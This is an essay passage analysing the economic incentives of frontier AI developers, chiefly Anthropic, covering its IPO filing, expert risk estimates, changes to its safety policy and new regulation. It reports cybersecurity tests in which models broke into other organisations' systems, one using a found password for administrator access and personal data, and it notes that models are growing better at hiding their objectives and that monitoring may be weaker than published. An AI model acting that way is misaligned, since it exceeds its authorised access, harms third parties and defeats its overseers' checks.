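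Investors can also penalize companies for holding back on AI. Yu and colleagues describe Apple as the only one of the seven largest American technology companies that did not sharply increase its spending on AI, though they give no sign that fear of harm was the reason. Apple's share price fell in June 2025 after its AI announcements disappointed investors. Apple saw a benefit about six months later, when investors began to worry about an AI bubble and its shares held up better than those of several rivals.

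## The incentives of frontier AI developers

Most companies that use AI say little publicly about its most serious dangers. The companies that build frontier AI have warned that it could cause human extinction, yet they keep building it. No other firms speak so openly about serious harm from their own product, though a company may also issue such warnings to help sell its product.

### What developers say they expect

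In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a colleague then put the chance of extinction at more than 10%.

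A month later Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company must publish before first selling shares to the public. Risk factors filled 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket company SpaceX, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own people shared this concern. The company also warned, Nolan reports, that its ability to measure its models' behaviour may decline, because the models now write much of its code, carry out some of its safety research and have become better at hiding their objectives.

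Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

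### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting a product as so powerful that it must be dangerous. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) repeated the charge in June, when the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development days after confidentially filing to go public. The State of AI, a news site, concedes that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic, but doubts the company staged the September warnings to promote its share sale.

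That doubt seems right. Investors can sue a company over false or missing statements in a prospectus, so it is a poor place for insincere warnings. Anthropic also seems to have toned the danger down in its own prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and otherwise tried to sound as normal as possible. If alarm attracted investors, the prospectus would probably contain more of it. A researcher who resigns shortly before a record share sale also gives something up, so the resignation is better evidence of belief than an interview.

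A sceptic can accept that the developers are sincere but still think they are wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without fear. The description is accurate, but it does not show that agents are harmless, because this simple loop was enough to gain administrator access to a stranger's system.

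### What outside experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark that does not rely on developers' own statements. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the five years to late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

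The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. They put competition between developers, which pushes companies to release unsafe systems, at 16.6%. With pragmatic precautions, they estimated that five risks would stay above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

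These figures are not comparable with Amodei's because the study's definition of catastrophe includes losses of just over $100 billion, which are far less severe than human extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 3% this century, less than a third of Amodei's lowest estimate.

The probabilities also look too high when taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count under two headings, so the experts may not believe the total is that high. But they rated each risk separately, and people who do that often overestimate the total. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

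The study is more useful for understanding s, the share of the harm that the developer bears in the decision rule. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the harm, and assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing it.

### The decision rule for a developer

Anthropic's finances give a sense of B, the gain from adopting (for a developer, building and releasing a model). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). In November it sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is about 22 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate, so investors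 are paying mostly for models that Anthropic has yet to build.

L, the loss from holding back while rivals go ahead, is also large. Anthropic told investors that its success depends heavily on having the best frontier models, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports its warning that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. The company has also raised L by committing about $895 billion, or thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, mostly to computing power. Some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. A developer with such bills would lose much more from a long pause than one that rents its computers by the month.

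The size of the harm matters less to the developer than to anyone else, because the developer can't pay out more than it is worth. The table's figures are based on a value of $10 million per life, close to the one American regulators use, and on the generous assumption that Anthropic could hand over its full $1.5 trillion value.

| Disaster | Total loss | Largest share Anthropic could pay |
|---|---|---|
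| $100 billion of damage | $100 billion | 100% |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 15% |
| The death of everyone in the United States | $3,400 trillion | 0.04% |

The first two rows both meet the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, although one is a hundred times as bad as the other. Anthropic could in principle pay for the smaller loss. After a million deaths, though, its shares would be worth far less, and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand would cover about 1.3% of the loss. Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

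Suppose a new model adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss is $1.5 billion, so they gain on average if the release otherwise raises the company's value by slightly more than 0.1%. This is true whether the disaster would kill a thousand people or everyone. A developer's managers would die in an extinction too, whereas DuPont's executives could avoid drinking the contaminated water. But as the race models showed, even a loss that would affect every competitor may not deter a firm that is sure a rival will go ahead anyway.

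Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial stake generally elects most of the board, while the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

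Even slight concern for outsiders would greatly increase the losses that a developer's managers weigh before a risky release. Suppose they count each dollar of strangers' losses as one cent of the company's own. If a release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States, shareholders' expected loss would be $150 million. Counting strangers' losses would add $3.4 billion, more than twenty times as much. A developer with any real concern for the public therefore needs a strong reason to go ahead with such a release.

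Amodei's reason concerns Δp, the risk that the firm's own participation adds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a careful company can lower the danger from the whole industry, and he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

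If the industry would have a 15% chance of causing extinction without Anthropic and a 14% chance with it, Anthropic's Δp (its effect on that probability) is minus one percentage point. In that case, the more Anthropic cares about strangers, the more eager it should be to continue. If it instead raises the risk to 16%, the same concern should make it stop. So Anthropic and its harshest critics mostly disagree about whether its participation lowers or raises the risk.

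Some evidence supports Amodei. In September 2023 Anthropic published its safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. But Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, and Amodei, as a founder of a company worth $1.5 trillion, has a strong motive to judge its influence favourably.

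### Lessons from cameras, the internet and the cloud

Camera makers could ignore botnets because the damage fell on strangers. Much of the harm that the Delphi experts fear, including fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation, would also fall on outsiders. The comparison fits extinction less well, because the developer would be among the victims. A small camera maker could also reason that criminals would use another company's devices if its own were secure. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a single careless release or theft could make a difference.

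Fining companies for skipping a precaution, as Britain does with shared passwords, should work well with AI developers too. A regulator can check whether a developer has tested a model or reported an incident without tracing any harm to the developer.

The internet comparison is less helpful. Companies that connected in the 1990s expected losses they could repair, and they soon had survey figures on what attacks cost. AI developers have no history of catastrophic losses, and a run of safe releases is weak evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. A developer also cannot recall a dangerous model once criminals have copied it, which weakens Gans's case for learning through early use.

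Firms that feared the cloud often had good reason to move anyway, because their own servers were less secure. AI developers make a similar argument when they compare themselves with less careful rivals. Researchers could eventually test the argument for the cloud by comparing hospitals' breach records before and after a move, but they cannot test the developers' argument about extinction this way, because no such record exists and a developer cannot repeat the experiment.

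The danger of shared dependence applies almost unchanged to frontier AI, since so many businesses rely on the same few models. Anthropic also told investors that an incident at any frontier developer could damage all the developers through public backlash and sweeping regulation. The nuclear utilities that inspected one another faced the same threat, but unlike AI developers, they hardly competed.

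### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first framework set out a system of safety levels that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. This pledge did not depend on what anyone else did, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since both changed their policies to take competitors into account.

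| Date | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pledges to pause if safety measures fall behind |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pledge to pause and adds commitments that depend on competitors |

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause that lets it relax its safety requirements in response to a less careful competitor. Before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within days. If several developers adopted the same rule, the least careful company could determine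 how far the others relaxed, even though each stayed somewhat more careful than that company.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, cites a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to follow the industry-wide standard only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

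In an assurance game, a firm should offer to hold back if the others do. That offer works only if each firm can check on the others, but here each developer judges for itself whether its rivals have done enough. Anthropic also admits that the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses while others race on without strong protections, has not yet arisen, which means it gave up its firm promise in advance.

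How much was lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments from any developer worthless. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and the new policy adds regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. But a firm pledge might have reassured rivals that Anthropic would stop, and a conditional one gives them less reason to stop too.

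### Restraint that cost something

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was good at hacking. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software before others gained similar abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

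Anthropic gave up some sales during those two months, though its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. It also had self-interested reasons to be careful, since victims might have traced attacks to its customers. Even so, while defenders prepared, it held back a product that people wanted. DuPont did less, although a much cheaper precaution was available to it.

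Anthropic also let outsiders examine its work more than any law required. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in October, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

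A company that gives a reviewer evidence against itself behaves differently from DuPont, whose lawyers taught employees what not to write down. But METR's reassurance depends on the models' limits, which Anthropic expects to recede. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI contributes enough to AI research to double the speed of progress. If capability would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, by the company's measure, it would grow 81-fold at double the speed. On 2 November, Rijo reports, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Eight days later, in another amendment to its S-1, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

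Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical AI development and running ambitious security projects, but not to the standard it recommends for the industry. Under that standard, a developer should make a strong case that even its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence against Mowshowitz's conclusion in October, based on the company's S-1, that it would not slow frontier AI development unilaterally. How much the pause hurts Anthropic will depend on how long it lasts and what rivals release in the meantime.

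The pause also covers only part of the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that known kinds of misalignment were more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use of its models than through customers' use. Stopping general release protects the public from criminals who would misuse a new model, but it does much less to reduce the risk from a misaligned model that already writes the company's code.

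Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but outsiders cannot check whether it is keeping this promise, because only the company knows what it believes.

### What the law changes

Three American states and the European Union now regulate frontier developers directly.

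| Law | When it applies | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large developers publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year |
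| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers |

Most of the fines are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California can fine one up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter. A release that raised the company's value by 0.1% would add $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 fines of that size.

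European fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. A fine that size is large enough to influence decisions about precautions, but it is less than 0.1% of the company's value. The power to keep a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat, because a developer with fixed computing bills cannot easily give up its European customers.

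The state laws do more to change what people know. DuPont kept quiet about the chemical it had found in local tap water. In California, a frontier developer that hid a comparable discovery would break the law if the discovery amounted to a critical safety incident, and whistleblowers who reported it would have legal protection. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as the first that a state has required of these companies. The audits should make it harder for a developer to believe its own reassurances without checking them.

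None of the three state laws changes L much, because each mainly holds a developer to a framework it writes itself. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but lets them change the frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the voluntary policy can go beyond what the law requires and can define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the documents separate may be sensible, but it leaves the most ambitious promises in the ones that are easiest to change.

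To reduce L, a law would have to restrain all the competitors at once. Amodei now proposes legislation with five elements, including outside evaluators embedded in each company, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and rules on the pace of frontier development. If such rules covered every serious rival, Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge to pause would largely disappear. American legislation would not cover Chinese developers, so Amodei also wants coordination with China.

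### How much safety would be worth buying

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, offers a way to judge how much society should want developers to spend on reducing that risk. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the money people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP per person.

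Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if people place no value on future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace. No developer could pay that much, and none has a financial reason to try. Eliminating a 1% chance of losing the whole company would be worth $15 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, while eliminating a 1% chance of death for everyone in the United States would be worth $34 trillion by Jones's method.

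The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the risk is real and reasonably near. The second is that people value avoiding a large risk about as much as their behaviour towards small risks implies. That probably makes the estimate too high, because people can't pay more than they have. The third and most important is that the spending reduces the risk. Spending $300 billion a year for ten years would cost $3 trillion, which would be worth it if it lowered Americans' risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. For someone who accepts Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, removing less than one-hundredth of the danger would be enough.

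METR's review gives some reason to doubt that money alone would achieve even that, because researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a model is safe. But Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, mostly through lost economic activity rather than purchases of equipment. Society could make a similar sacrifice for AI safety by accepting slower progress and later benefits, even before anyone knows which safety research to fund.
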